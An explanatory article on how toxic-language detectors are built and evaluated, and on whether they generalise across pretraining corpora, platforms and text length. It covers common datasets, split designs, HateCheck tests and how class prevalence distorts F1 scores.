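# Do toxic-language detectors generalise across pretraining data, text domain and text length?

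## What is a toxic-language detector, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

A toxic-language detector is a model that labels a piece of text as toxic or non-toxic, or gives it a score that becomes a label once someone chooses a cut-off. Toxic language is an umbrella term for abusive, insulting, threatening or hateful text, though the exact definition varies between datasets. Most detectors today start as general language models, which learn from a very large amount of ordinary text before they are trained to detect toxicity.

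A detector generalises if it keeps working in conditions its developers didn't have in mind. People rely on this when they train a detector on tweets and then run it on a newspaper's comment section, switch to a newer base model, or give the detector whole conversations instead of single lines.

Websites were early users of Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers then found other uses for it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) sorts 223 papers by how they used it: 83 tested it as a detector, 50 measured the toxicity of online discussion, 29 filtered toxic text out of the data for training language models, and 61 evaluated such models with it, mostly by grading their output.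 Sometimes it both filtered a model's training data and later graded that model's output.

Perspective will remain available until 31 December 2026, less than four weeks from now, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues discuss include Detoxify, a free library; OpenAI's moderation service; and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to classify the prompts and answers of an AI system. Anyone who chooses one of these is assuming that a detector built on other people's text will work on their own.

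### Following one comment through a detector

The comment "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" comes from *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the post in which the content-moderation company Unitary introduced Detoxify.

One way to build a detector is to fine-tune a pretrained encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. The classic encoder is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Software first splits the comment into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. The eight words here are common, so each is probably one token, while a rare slur or a deliberate misspelling would be split into several. The software then adds a special marker token at the front. In the smaller BERT, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers of computation update each vector using all the others. The marker's final vector serves as a summary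 of the whole comment.

An output layer then multiplies that summary by one set of weights per label. This gives a number *t* for toxic and a number *n* for non-toxic, and the score is

e^t / (e^t + e^n).

Fine-tuning means showing the network labelled texts and adjusting all of its roughly 110 million weights so that the right label gets a higher probability. Detoxify's models score several types of toxicity separately instead of choosing between two labels, but they turn tokens into scores in much the same way.

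Detoxify gives the essay comment a toxicity score of 99.70%, so a threshold of 50% classifies it as toxic. Deleting the word "stupid" lowers the score to 0.05%. In log-odds, the scale on which the output layer works, the score falls from about +5.8 to about −7.6. Most readers would call the comment grumbling, and Unitary lists this case as a known limitation.

The other way is to prompt a large language model without changing its weights. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) tell the model that it is an expert in linguistic and sociological analysis, list what counts as toxic (negative stereotyping, hate speech, threats, abusive language and so on), ask for a final line in a fixed format, and then give it the comment. The model converts the instruction and comment into tokens and generates an answer one token at a time. A few lines of code then extract the label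 from the answer. The instruction doesn't specify whether "stupid" counts as abusive language, so whether the essay comment gets flagged depends on whether the model's output treats it as such.

A prompted model may not give a score. The prompt in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of hate speech in Roman Urdu, allows only a 1 or 0, with no explanation. A developer who wants a score can compare the probabilities of those two digits, if the model's provider exposes them. Prompting is attractive because the definition of toxicity is written in plain words that anyone can edit, whereas a fine-tuned detector's definition is implicit in its training labels. Guard models combine the two approaches, since their developers have trained them to judge text and the user still supplies a written policy.

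A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a handful of labelled texts. It's unclear whether the examples help. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites work in which few-shot prompting brings general models up to the level of fine-tuned specialists. But *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that no few-shot prompt matched the zero-shot one. Atil and colleagues found that examples improved toxicity detection in only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only with three or more examples.

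### Two kinds of corpus

The word "corpus" causes confusion in this field because it can mean either of two very different bodies of text.

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of unlabelled text from which a language model first learns. BERT's contained 800 million words from books and 2,500 million words from English Wikipedia, and nobody had marked any of it as toxic or harmless. BERT learned by predicting the 15% of tokens that the training procedure hid, so the correct answers came from the text itself.

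A labelled training set is a collection of texts that people have marked as toxic or not, and it is much smaller than the pretraining data. OLID, a standard set of tweets, has 13,240 training examples. Even Civil Comments, which is unusually large, has 1.8 million comments of about 51 words each. That comes to about 93 million words, or 3% of the text used to pretrain BERT.

A detector can depend on either its labelled data or its pretraining corpus. The labelled data can teach it false shortcuts. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) points to an earlier dataset in which over 93% of the texts that mention Jewish people are toxic, so a model fine-tuned on it can score well by treating the mention as evidence of toxicity. The pretraining corpus plausibly matters too, though less obviously. If a dialect or a coded insult rarely occurs in it, the model's vectors for those words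 are poor, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled tweets may not fix them. Developers who suspect this problem sometimes add continued pretraining, a further round of training on unlabelled text of a chosen kind, before they fine-tune.

A zero-shot detector is not trained on labelled examples of the task, but the chat model behind it has usually had plenty of other supervised training, which can make comparisons hard to interpret. *xList-Hate* (2026) therefore fine-tuned its detectors from base models, which have had no instruction training, so that any gain would come from the hate-speech labels.

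### Three claims of independence

A text's domain is its platform, genre and topic. Research covers domains unevenly. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) reviewed 140 publications and found that they studied English far more than 31 other languages, and Twitter far more than other platforms. Scattered work covered news comments, Wikipedia discussions, extremist forums and World of Warcraft chat. Topics ranged from refugees and elections to single events such as the Charlie Hebdo attack.

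Text length is simpler to define. It is the number of characters, words or tokens in a text. Length can affect a detector's score for mechanical reasons. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point had no effect on the score.

"Does it generalise?" then breaks up into three separate claims:

- Independence from pretraining data: replace the pretraining corpus, keep the labelled training set and the test texts, and the detector does as well as before.
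- Independence from domain: keep the detector, move from tweets to (say) Wikipedia comments of the same length and labelled by the same rule, and it does as well as before.
- Independence from length: keep the detector and the domain, make the texts longer or shorter, and it does as well as before.

Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. For example, a detector might work on every platform, but only for short posts. "As well as before" refers to error rates over many texts, so two detectors can have the same error rates and still disagree about particular comments. Presumably nobody expects any of the claims to hold exactly, so the important question is how much performance drops.

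### Measuring how well a detector does

Measuring the drop takes a few standard quantities, and a real result shows how they work. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced OLID and tested several models on 860 of its tweets. The best was a convolutional network, a design older than BERT. Their published rates imply these counts, to within a few tweets:

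| | Flagged as offensive | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled offensive | 151 | 89 | 240 |
| Labelled not offensive | 43 | 577 | 620 |

A table like this is a confusion matrix, and everything else follows from it.

- Prevalence is the share of texts labelled toxic: 240 / 860, or 28%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are labelled toxic: 151 / 194 = 0.78.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags: 151 / 240 = 0.63.
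- The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags: 43 / 620 = 0.07.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.70.
- Macro-F1 repeats the F1 calculation with "not offensive" as the class to find, which gives 0.90, and takes the plain average of the two: 0.80.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021) reports a BERT detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of only 0.38, which gives an ordinary average of about 0.67 but an F1 of 0.54. F1 has limitations too, but most papers report it.

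Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, the score above which a detector calls a text toxic. Raising the threshold never increases recall, and it usually increases precision. Studies that use Perspective often set the threshold at 0.7. Atil and colleagues tuned it on their own data to 0.20, where Perspective had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.77.

Measuring how well a detector generalises requires two scores. The in-domain score comes from test texts in the same dataset as the labelled training set, and the cross-dataset score comes from a dataset the detector never trained on. The transfer gap is the in-domain score minus the cross-dataset score. For example, a detector with an in-domain F1 of 0.80 and a cross-dataset F1 of 0.65 has a transfer gap of 0.15.

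Fine-tuning's lead over prompting on in-domain scores ranges from small to large, depending on the model. In tests by Atil and colleagues, fine-tuned RoBERTa (a better-trained BERT) had an F1 of 0.79, against 0.77 for GPT-4o with a zero-shot prompt and 0.79 for the reasoning model o4-mini. These scores are close to a tie, but the prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Smaller models seem to gain more from labelled data. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 59.8 with a prompt and 81.0 after fine-tuning on a collection of datasets that included the one it was tested on.

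### The datasets that keep coming back

Six datasets account for much of the evidence on this subject.

Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments come from a public competition on the site Kaggle. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) reports about 230,000 comments, with six overlapping labels such as threat and insult. *Toxic Comments Hunter* (2022) found that about 10% of the training comments were toxic.

Civil Comments is the archive of a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. Each comment's score is the fraction of annotators who called it toxic, and a score of 0.5 or more usually counts as toxic. The totals here are from *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), and the average length is from *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019).

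For OLID, Zampieri and colleagues searched Twitter for phrases like "she is" and "gun control", which they chose partly to keep the share of offensive tweets near 30%. They counted swearing as offensive even when it had no target.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) labels posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, as hateful, offensive or normal. Gab supplies 88% of the hateful posts and Twitter 74% of the normal ones, so a model could partly separate hateful from normal posts by learning to tell the two sites apart.

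Hartvigsen and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to generate every statement in ToxiGen. The statements are about 13 minority groups, and nearly all are free of slurs and swearing. They labelled each statement by whether its prompt was toxic, and Atil and colleagues later found those labels particularly noisy.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Implicit Hate dataset, which contains tweets from US hate groups with the openly abusive ones filtered out. Only 3.2% of its hateful tweets contain expletives, compared with about 70% in one older Twitter dataset. The number of tweets used varies slightly between papers; *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses 21,480.

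| Dataset | Source | Size | Typical length | Share labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia discussions | about 230,000 | a line to several paragraphs | about 10% |
| Civil Comments | news-site comments | 1,999,516 | 51 words on average | 8% |
| OLID | tweets | 14,100 | one tweet, up to 280 characters | 33% |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab posts | 20,148 | 23 tokens on average | 59%, or 31% if only "hateful" counts |
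| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 274,186 | 90 characters on average | 50% |
| Implicit Hate | tweets from US hate groups | 22,584 | one tweet, mostly up to 140 characters | 40% |

When a detector moves from ToxiGen to Civil Comments, the text it classifies is written by newspaper readers instead of a machine, is roughly three times as long on average, and is toxic in one case in twelve instead of half. If the detector's F1 falls, any of these changes could be responsible.

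## How can an experiment separate the effects of pretraining data, domain and length?

The obvious way to measure the effect of one factor is to change it and keep everything else the same. This is hard to do with toxic language, because researchers mostly work with datasets and models that other people have already released, and those differ in several ways at once. Most experiments use one of seven designs:

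| Design | What changes | What stays the same | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | which texts are in the test set | dataset, label definition, model | little, since this only gives the in-domain baseline |
| Train on one dataset, test on all | the test dataset | the detector | domain, label definition, prevalence, length |
| Leave one dataset out | the dataset missing from training | the base model | all of those, plus the size and make-up of the training data |
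| Compare released pretrained models | the base model | labelled training set, test texts | corpus, model size, tokeniser, length of training |
| Pretrain the same model on altered text | the pretraining corpus | architecture, tokeniser, training steps | toxicity and whatever else the alteration removed, such as a dialect |
| Insert toxic sentences into longer inputs | the surrounding text | the toxic sentence | length, position, the artificial join |
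| Hand-built functional tests | a few words in a short sentence | label definition and, roughly, length | the tested ability and the artificial wording |

### Splitting one dataset

By default, researchers split a dataset at random, training on 80% or 90% of it and testing on the rest. The two parts then match in platform, annotators, label definition, prevalence and length, apart from chance differences. This makes the in-domain score a useful baseline, but the score is inflated when posts by one author end up in both parts and the detector has learned that author's habits.

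Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, looked for much harder test sets inside the same dataset. Their method uses a detector's internal vectors to decide which texts to hold out:

1. They set aside 10% of the dataset for later and fine-tune a model such as BERT on the rest. For each text they keep the marker token's final vector. Distances between vectors with hundreds of numbers can be unreliable, so they also try vectors of 10, 50 or 200 numbers. They get these either from UMAP, an algorithm that compresses vectors while trying to keep neighbours together, or from a "bottleneck", a narrow extra layer that they train along with the model.
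2. They group the vectors with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They try values of *k* from 3 to 50.
3. They move clusters into the test set until it holds 10% of the data. The classes must have the same proportions in training and test, so a change in prevalence can't explain a lower score.
4. They fine-tune models on the remaining texts and test them on the held-out ones.

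They choose clusters in step 3 by one of two rules. The subset-sum split selects whole clusters whose class counts add up to the target, regardless of where the clusters lie. For example, if the test set needs 25 hateful and 75 non-hateful texts, it could combine a cluster of 10 hateful and 30 non-hateful texts with another of 15 and 45. The closest split starts with the cluster farthest from all the others, then adds its nearest neighbours, and finally adds single texts until the test set is full, which removes one connected region from the training data.

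The datasets were 22,317 Reddit comments, 23.5% labelled hateful, and HateXplain, which has three classes. The table gives F1 for the hateful class on Reddit and macro-F1 over the three classes on HateXplain, both multiplied by 100. The HateXplain figures for the new splits, which use the bottleneck of 50 numbers, come from *Latent Feature-Based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper.

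| Model | Reddit, random | HateXplain, random | HateXplain, subset-sum | HateXplain, closest | Fall, random to closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.0 | 66.0 | 49.1 | 27.1 | 38.9 |
| BERT-medium | 81.6 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 21.6 | 38.6 |
| HateBERT | 82.3 | 66.3 | 50.8 | 21.7 | 44.6 |
| RoBERTa | 82.2 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 29.5 | 34.6 |

On the closest split of HateXplain, every model did worse than random guessing, which would score about 33. On Reddit, the closest split lowered F1 from about 82 to between 0 and 25 in most cases. Accuracy there was mostly 65% to 75%, below the 76.5% a detector would get by calling every comment harmless.

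The result does not seem to come from the split ruining the training data. On the 10% set aside at the start, the HateXplain models did about as well as models trained on a random split, scoring 64.8 for BERT-base, 60.8 for BERT-medium and 65.4 for RoBERTa. (The thesis prints identical figures for HateBERT and BERT-base, probably a copying error.) The split's test texts are also hard for models that were not used to choose them. When Züfle built the split with one model and tested another, macro-F1 was between 26 and 39.

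It's less clear why these texts are hard. In a two-dimensional plot of RoBERTa's vectors, the held-out texts lie in a mixed region between the normal and the hateful posts. The closest split therefore selects borderline texts and also removes similar texts from training, so the fall in score combines the two effects. A useful control would put half of the texts from this region back into the training data and test on the other half.

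When Züfle clustered the Reddit comments by vectors from models that had not yet been fine-tuned, F1 on the closest split stayed above 76 in 13 of 16 variants, and the lowest was 63. Those vectors presumably group texts by topic and style, so unfamiliar topics within Reddit seem to lower F1 less than texts that are already hard for a fine-tuned model to classify.

Text length does not explain the falls in performance either, since Züfle and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two in either dataset. Word overlap correlated with the falls on HateXplain (−0.51) but not on Reddit. The evidence on platform is contradictory. The thesis reports a correlation of 0.69 between model scores and the imbalance of Gab and Twitter posts, whereas the paper reports 0.05 between that imbalance and the falls. I therefore would not read these splits as a measure of domain shift. They approximate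 a worst case, and Züfle and colleagues expect them to underestimate performance in real use.

### Moving to another dataset

A researcher can fine-tune a detector on one dataset, test it on every dataset, and repeat this with each dataset as the training set. Six datasets give a table of 36 scores, with the in-domain scores on the diagonal. The GenOffense benchmark uses offensive-language datasets in this kind of experiment. Scores in the same row come from the same detector, but the test sets may not be equally difficult, so it helps to compare scores within a column too. If a detector trained on tweets has an F1 of 0.60 on Implicit Hate, and one trained on Implicit Hate itself gets only 0.65, the first detector's low score is mostly due to the difficulty of the test set.

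Another design is to train on five of the six datasets and test on the sixth, repeating this until each dataset has been the test set once. This is closer to what developers do, since they would normally train on all the data available. But the training data changes each time, and so does its size. Civil Comments makes up 78% of the texts in the six datasets described earlier, so leaving it out makes the training set much smaller. Drawing the same number of texts from each dataset keeps the size constant, but the datasets' label definitions still conflict.

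Definitions of toxicity can conflict severely, even on the same dataset. HSOL is a set of 24,783 tweets that annotators sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts the offensive tweets as toxic, while *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) counts them as non-hateful, which leaves only 5.8% of the dataset in the hateful class. A detector trained on one version of HSOL could score much lower on the other, even though the tweets are the same.

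A new dataset may also be too similar to the old one to test generalisation well. To address this, Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark covering toxicity and four other language tasks. For each task, they choose a large, varied training set (Civil Comments for toxicity) and collect candidate test sets, allowing at most one from each source. They convert each text into a vector with SimCSE, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and measure the similarity of two datasets by the cosine between their average vectors. After discarding similar candidates, they fine-tune T5-large, a general language model, on the training set and prefer the test sets on which it does worst.

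| Candidate | Source | Average length in words | Similarity to Civil Comments | Accuracy (%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | news comments | 51 | 100 | 87.2 | training set |
| OLID | Twitter | 23 | 76 | 85.0 | too similar |
| Hate Speech | Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum | 18 | 67 | 80.4 | too easy |
| HSOL | Twitter | 13 | 51 | 76.0 | same source as Implicit Hate |
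| AbuseAnalyzer | Gab | 14 | 80 | 74.4 | too similar |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 19 | 62 | 68.8 | kept |
| Implicit Hate | Twitter | 17 | 69 | 63.8 | kept |
| AdvCivil | altered Civil Comments | 71 | 95 | 57.5 | kept |

Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. They kept it despite its similarity to the original dataset because they wanted an adversarial test.

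*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the benchmark among tests of performance on unfamiliar data. But its test sets were selected at least as much for difficulty as for being unlike Civil Comments. T5 did fairly well on HSOL, the least similar candidate. Average accuracy falls by 24 points on the three test sets that Yuan and colleagues kept, and by only 8 on the four they rejected. The 24-point drop is a reasonable stress test but a poor estimate of the drop on a typical new dataset.

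BOSS does not isolate domain either. Two of its three test sets have texts about a third as long as those in Civil Comments, and the other has longer texts. The proportion of toxic texts also seems to change drastically. T0, an older model that Yuan and colleagues prompted without examples, had an accuracy of 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples, had accuracies of 89.7% and 20.2%. Most likely, T0 labelled nearly every text toxic, LLaMA-7B labelled almost none toxic, and toxic texts are the majority in AdvCivil but a minority in Civil Comments.

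This could also explain why, in the same paper, accuracy on AdvCivil fell as accuracy on Civil Comments rose, across model sizes and amounts of training. Yuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to shortcuts that work on the original comments and fail on the altered ones. But a detector that labelled fewer comments toxic as it improved on Civil Comments would produce the same pattern.

Prompted models raise another difficulty because their pretraining data may include public test sets. Yuan and colleagues point out that the only certain distribution shift for such a model is over time, so a safe test needs texts written after its training data ends.

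### Changing the pretraining corpus

The simplest way to study pretraining is to swap one released model for another, then fine-tune and test both on the same data. But RoBERTa differs from BERT in much more than its corpus. Its developers used over ten times as much text, larger batches, a different tokeniser and a modified training task. The size of the RoBERTa in these experiments is also unclear. Züfle lists it at 355 million parameters, against 110 million for BERT-base, while the paper calls it RoBERTa-base, which is a much smaller model.

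Model size can easily matter more than the pretraining corpus. On random splits of HateXplain, BERT-base beat the smaller BERT-medium by 5.8 points. HateBERT, a BERT model further pretrained on abusive Reddit posts, beat BERT-base by about 0.3 points.

Continued pretraining allows a better comparison because the model keeps its size and tokeniser, but the baseline should be the model it started from. HateBERT was trained from uncased BERT, which ignores capital letters, whereas Züfle and colleagues compared it with cased BERT, which keeps them. HateBERT also had extra training, so the proper control is uncased BERT with equally long extra training on ordinary text.

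Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, compares BERT models adapted to both the domain and the period of the test texts with models adapted to the domain only. Adapting to the period as well did not further improve classification, although detectors fine-tuned on one period generally did better on past texts than on future ones. Date is therefore another way in which two datasets from the same platform can differ.

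The strictest design is to pretrain the same model from scratch on two versions of a corpus, for example with and without toxic passages. Everything else can stay the same, but each version requires a full pretraining run, and a toxicity filter may also remove harmless text about particular groups.

### Changing only the length

An insertion test changes the length of a text while keeping the toxic sentence the same. The researcher takes a toxic sentence that the detector flags on its own, surrounds it with harmless sentences, and runs the detector again. If the detector now misses it, the added text caused the miss. Comparing short comments with long ones would mix the effect of length with other differences, because people write long comments about different subjects and probably insult each other in different ways.

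The experiment also needs to control for position, because a sentence at the end of a long input may fall outside the part that the detector processes. Placing the same sentence at the start, in the middle and at the end separates the effect of position from that of length. Deciding how to label the whole text is harder. Most annotators would presumably still label an otherwise harmless page toxic if it contained a death threat, but they may disagree if it contained one mild insult.

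### Hand-built tests

HateCheck is organised by ability instead of by dataset. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 functional tests. Each test is a set of short cases that checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

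Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women or Muslims. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers removed the unclear ones along with others from the same templates. The remaining 3,728 cases average about nine words, and 69% are hateful.

The HateCheck paper fine-tuned the same BERT model on two datasets, HSOL and a collection of 99,996 tweets, to show what its tests can reveal. Pretraining was identical, so any large difference should come from the labelled training data. The in-domain macro-F1 scores were almost the same, 70.8 and 70.3. The table gives percentage accuracy on HateCheck, with Perspective's "identity attack" score from December 2020 for comparison.

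| Cases | BERT, HSOL | BERT, larger set | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |
| All non-hateful cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Template cases about women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
| Template cases about disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 |

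Two detectors with nearly equal in-domain scores had very different weaknesses. Their overall accuracies on HateCheck were 63.2% and 60.2%, both below the 68.8% that a detector would get by labelling every case hateful.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one because, as Röttger and colleagues stress, a good result only rules out one particular weakness. The number of cases also overstates the amount of evidence, since a test with 140 cases may consist of 20 templates filled in for seven groups. The suite has its own label definition, under which "You make me sick", aimed at an individual, is non-hateful. A detector for toxic language in general would therefore be marked wrong for flagging it.

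Developers can also train a detector on the weaknesses that a test targets, even by accident. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes detectors trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions. The final detector correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its non-hateful ones. The paper warns that some of the training examples exploit the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so HateCheck may not be an independent test.

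*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies it to a prompted model. None of these suites can show whether detectors generalise across text length, because each case is a single short text.

### Crossing all three factors

A crossed design tests every combination of the three factors. A hypothetical experiment could use three pretraining corpora: ordinary web text, the same text without toxic passages, and the same text with added social-media posts. The test texts could come from four domains (Wikipedia comments, news comments, Reddit posts and chats with an AI system) and fall into three length bands (under 25 words, 25 to 100, and over 100). This gives 36 combinations. Tweets would not suit this design because a 280-character tweet is too short for the longest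 band.

The three base models need the same architecture, tokeniser and amount of training, and all are fine-tuned on the same labelled training set. One team of annotators labels every test text by one rule, and the proportion of toxic texts is the same in every cell. A random seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the texts. Each seed produces three fine-tuned detectors and 36 scores, so five seeds produce 15 detectors and 180 scores.

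Testing every combination of factors, rather than changing one factor at a time, shows whether the factors interact. Suppose recall is 0.80 on short news comments, 0.75 on short Wikipedia comments and 0.70 on long news comments. If the effects of domain and length simply add up, recall on long Wikipedia comments should be 0.65. If it is 0.50 instead, length lowers recall by 0.25 on Wikipedia but by only 0.10 on news sites, so no single figure for the effect of length would be right for both.

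The main obstacle is sample size. Recall depends only on the toxic texts in a cell. If there are *n* of them and recall is *p*, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 100 toxic texts and a recall of 0.80, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 8 percentage points, either way, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. The uncertainty is larger when comparing two cells with different texts. If recall is 0.80 in one and 0.70 in the other, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points.

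Corpora are easier to compare than domains or lengths because all three detectors are tested on the same texts. Suppose that, out of 100 toxic texts, one detector catches 12 that another misses and misses 2 that the other catches. The difference is again 10 points, but the margin of error shrinks to about 7 because the texts on which they agree no longer add noise. Averaging over the 12 cells for each corpus also reduces the margin. With 1,200 toxic test texts, the margin on a recall of 0.80 is about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 for the 300 texts in a single domain. More seeds reduce the noise from training, but not the noise from having few test texts.

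Estimating the result for each combination of domain and length to within 3 points would take nearly 700 toxic texts per combination. If 8% of texts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, annotators would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen texts to fill all 12 combinations, compared with 15,000 for 100 toxic texts per combination.

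## What does an F1 score hide?

F1 changes with prevalence, the share of texts that are toxic, even if a detector catches the same fraction of toxic texts and wrongly flags the same fraction of clean ones. Most papers in this field compare datasets by F1, so a transfer gap can appear only because the datasets differ in prevalence.

### How prevalence enters the formula

Suppose a share π of the *N* texts in a test set is toxic, and a detector has recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*. It catches π*RN* toxic texts, misses π(1 − *R*)*N*, and wrongly flags (1 − π)*FN* clean ones. In counts, F1 is twice the catches divided by the sum of twice the catches, the misses and the false alarms. *N* cancels, which leaves

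F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F).

Recall is the share of toxic texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean texts it flags, so neither depends on the proportion of toxic to clean texts. Precision falls as the proportion of clean texts rises, because a larger pool of clean texts produces more false alarms.

A hypothetical detector with *R* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1 screens 10,000 texts. If half are toxic, it catches 4,000 of them and raises 500 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.84. If 10% are toxic, it catches 800 and raises 900 false alarms, and F1 is 0.59. If 1% are toxic, it still catches 80 of the 100 toxic texts but raises 990 false alarms, and F1 is 0.14.

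Toxicity rates differ enough between real platforms to change a detector's F1 score. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) estimated that 7.8% of comments on news topics in 2022 were toxic on Reddit and 12.9% on YouTube. At those rates, the detector above would have an F1 of 0.54 on Reddit and 0.65 on YouTube, despite working equally well on both.

Hate speech is rarer still. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 240,000 random tweets from a single day, and on average 0.7% were hateful. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports 0.16% on Nigerian Twitter, compared with 31% in English hate-speech datasets. The same detector would have an F1 of 0.79 if 31% of texts were hateful, 0.10 at 0.7% and 0.02 at 0.16%. To keep its F1 of 0.79 on the *HateDay* tweets with the same recall, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to below 0.2%.

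### The same model on original and balanced data

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, provide a clear example. Their main experiments are about long inputs, but they first prompted three small models from 2024 with one sentence at a time. They scored each model on the original datasets and on balanced samples, where half the sentences are toxic. They don't report false-positive rates, but these follow from the share of sentences flagged, *A*, and the precision, *P*:

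F = A(1 − P) / (1 − π).

For Llama-3 on the original Jigsaw comments, the false-positive rate is 0.375 × 0.717 / 0.892 = 0.30. The table gives Llama-3's results in percent, with false-positive rates calculated the same way.

| Dataset | Share toxic in original | Recall, original / balanced | False-positive rate, original / balanced | F1, original | F1, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Wikipedia comments | 10.8 | 98.4 / 98.0 | 30.1 / 30.3 | 44.0 | 85.9 |
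| OLID tweets | 33.2 | 89.4 / 87.3 | 58.2 / 58.3 | 58.4 | 71.1 |
| Implicit Hate | 38.1 | 89.1 / 92.0 | 60.0 / 59.9 | 62.2 | 73.1 |

Balancing the Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia comments nearly doubles Llama-3's F1, although the model behaves almost identically. Its F1 on these comments is its lowest for any domain on the original data but its highest on balanced data. Its recall is also highest, and its false-positive rate lowest, on the original Wikipedia comments.

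Balancing the sample also changes comparisons between models. Qwen-2.5, which has a false-positive rate of about 13% on Jigsaw, beats Llama-3 by 19 F1 points on the original data but by only 4.5 on the balanced sample.

Correcting for prevalence takes only arithmetic. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating precision and F1 for every test set at a single reference prevalence, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) derives the same correction for F1. With π = 0.5 and Llama-3's rates on the original Jigsaw data, the formula gives 86.1, close to the 85.9 that Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured.

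The correction assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new setting, and it needs good estimates of both. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that errors from small test sets can be large. For example, 5 false alarms among 500 clean texts give a false-positive rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%. With a recall of 0.8 and a prevalence of 1%, precision could then be anywhere from 26% to 71%.

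### What a detector scores for doing nothing

A detector that calls every text clean has a toxic-class F1 of 0, by the usual convention. For the clean class its recall is 1 and its precision is 1 − π, so the F1 of that class is 2(1 − π)/(2 − π). Macro-F1 is half of this:

macro-F1 (all clean) = (1 − π) / (2 − π).

A detector that calls every text non-toxic has a macro-F1 of 0.33 when half the texts are toxic, and its macro-F1 approaches 0.5 as toxic texts become rare. A detector that calls every text toxic has a toxic-class F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of texts that are toxic. This is 0.67 when half the texts are toxic.

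| Dataset | Share toxic | Accuracy, all clean | Macro-F1, all clean | F1, all toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 8% | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
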